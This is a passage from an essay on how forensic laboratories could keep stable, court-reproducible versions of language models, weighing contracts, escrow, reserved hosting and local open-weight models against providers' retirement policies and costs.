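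The standard requires the laboratory to choose and monitor its supplier by set criteria, but does not strictly require a visit. A laboratory seeking accreditation for a method that uses a hosted language model would need the usual validation and control charts, plus a supplier file with the provider's notices and a fallback for when the provider retires the model. An assessor could reasonably accept this for a tool that suggests wording a toxicologist checks against the chart, but would find it much harder to accept for a tool whose answers nobody can check by eye.

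### Routes to compliance

The simplest improvement is a better contract. FINOS's *Version (pinning) of the foundational model*, guidance from a foundation for the financial industry, recommends that customers require clear version numbers, release notes on changes in behaviour and training data, notice of new versions, and the right to stay on the old version until they have finished moving. None of the standard retirement policies gives that last right, because the provider sets the date in each. A forensic contract should add notice of changes to filters and server software, permission to run tests, and a duty to hand over fault records when a court asks. A single laboratory would have little chance of winning these terms, but a national police purchaser might succeed.

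The provider could also reserve machines for one customer and leave the model on them unchanged. OpenAI says this may sometimes be possible after a model's shutdown date, and AWS lets customers make private arrangements with the model's developer. Neither publishes a price. AWS warns that developers may charge more for access to older models in their final months. Reserved machines cost money even when idle, so a laboratory with a few hundred charts a week would pay a great deal per chart. Microsoft refuses extensions and retires its reserved deployments too.

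Microsoft keeps some fine-tuned models, which customers have trained further on their own examples, available for longer than the original models. For example, it retired the August 2024 version of GPT-4o in March 2026 but will run customers' fine-tuned copies until October 2027, more than three years after the version's release. A laboratory would have to validate its fine-tuned copy as a separate method. OpenAI's own service shuts down fine-tuned models at the same time as the original.

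A forensic software company could take on much of this work by selling numbered versions of a model. It could test each release, publish known faults as STRmix's developers do, and let laboratories decide when to install it. Laboratories could then share one set of validation studies, and each would verify that its own staff get the same results. But this helps only if the company controls the model. A product built on another company's model, as Axon's Draft One is, is subject to that supplier's retirement dates even if the vendor numbers its own releases.

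Under escrow, the provider would deposit a copy of the model with an independent body, which would release or run it only under agreed conditions, such as a court order. Businesses have long used escrow for source code, usually to protect customers if a supplier goes bankrupt. Unlike Anthropic's promise, escrow could outlast the company. The deposit would have to include the server software and filters as well as the weights. The escrow body would also need suitable chips, staff who could run the model, and enough security to prevent theft by competitors and foreign governments. Providers would probably resist, and a court-approved testing service run by the provider would be cheaper.

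The last option is to run an open-weight model in the laboratory. The files are easy to store. Qwen3-235B, which Thinking Machines Lab used in its repeatability tests, has about 235 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up 470 gigabytes and fit on one ordinary disk. Running the model requires several of the most expensive chips, because most of the weights must be in memory at once. A model with eight billion weights needs about 16 gigabytes and can run on a good desktop graphics card. A laboratory that rents an open-weight model from a host can still lose access when the host retires it. AWS will retire several on 30 March 2027, including versions of Meta's Llama and DeepSeek's R1, and customers who want to keep using them will have to obtain the files and run them elsewhere.

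Open-weight models are usually less capable than the best hosted ones, especially if they are small enough to run on a single computer. How much this matters depends on the task. If the best hosted model misread 1 per cent of charts and a local one 2 per cent, the toxicologist would have ten more errors to catch in every thousand charts. The laboratory can measure that difference and decide whether it is acceptable, but it cannot do the same for changes a provider will make to a hosted model next year. A laboratory running its own model would also need someone who can maintain the system.

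A local model seems the better choice for results that go to court as evidence, because the laboratory controls both the version and when it changes. Small laboratories without engineers could get most of the same benefit from a vendor's product built on open weights. A hosted model is easier to justify for drafting, where a person can check every line and the saved draft matters more than the ability to rerun the model.

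### The providers' case

Providers have good reasons not to promise that a model will never change. Some faults are dangerous, and OpenAI, Microsoft and AWS all allow for faster retirement or exceptions on safety, security or compliance grounds. A strict freeze in April 2025 would have obliged OpenAI to keep serving the flattering version of GPT-4o. A laboratory would not want a model with a known security hole either. But even when a fix is urgent, the provider could stop the old version at once, tell customers what was wrong and keep a copy for later testing. The laboratory would lose the tool for a while but would know which results to review.

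Cost makes it hard to keep old models in public service. Anthropic says that the cost and complexity of serving models rise roughly in line with the number it serves, and that retiring old models makes room for new ones. A provider could instead load an old model for one day a month and run every test that courts had approved. This would cost a small fraction of what continuous service does, though the provider would still have to keep the old software working.

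Trade secrecy justifies protecting weights and hidden instructions, but it does not prevent a provider from publishing the date of each change or, as Replicate does, attaching a content hash to each deployment. A hash identifies a file without revealing what is in it. Providers have a stronger reason to keep the details of safety filters secret, since publishing them could help people evade the filters. A provider could give those details in confidence to an assessor or a court's expert.

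The commercial argument may matter most. In December 2026 Google's Gemini 4 Carbon cost $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, according to Releasebot. If a chart used 2,000 tokens each way, reading it would cost about five cents. If each of the 92 accredited forensic bodies that UKAS counted submitted 50,000 charts a year, their combined spending would be about $220,000, which is too little for any large provider to redesign its release process.

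Makers of drugs and medical devices, like forensic laboratories, need stable versions, because they also have regulators to satisfy. The FINOS list shows that financial firms want much the same contract terms. Providers would have more reason to offer notice of system changes, longer overlaps between versions and paid access to retired models if all these customers asked for them together.
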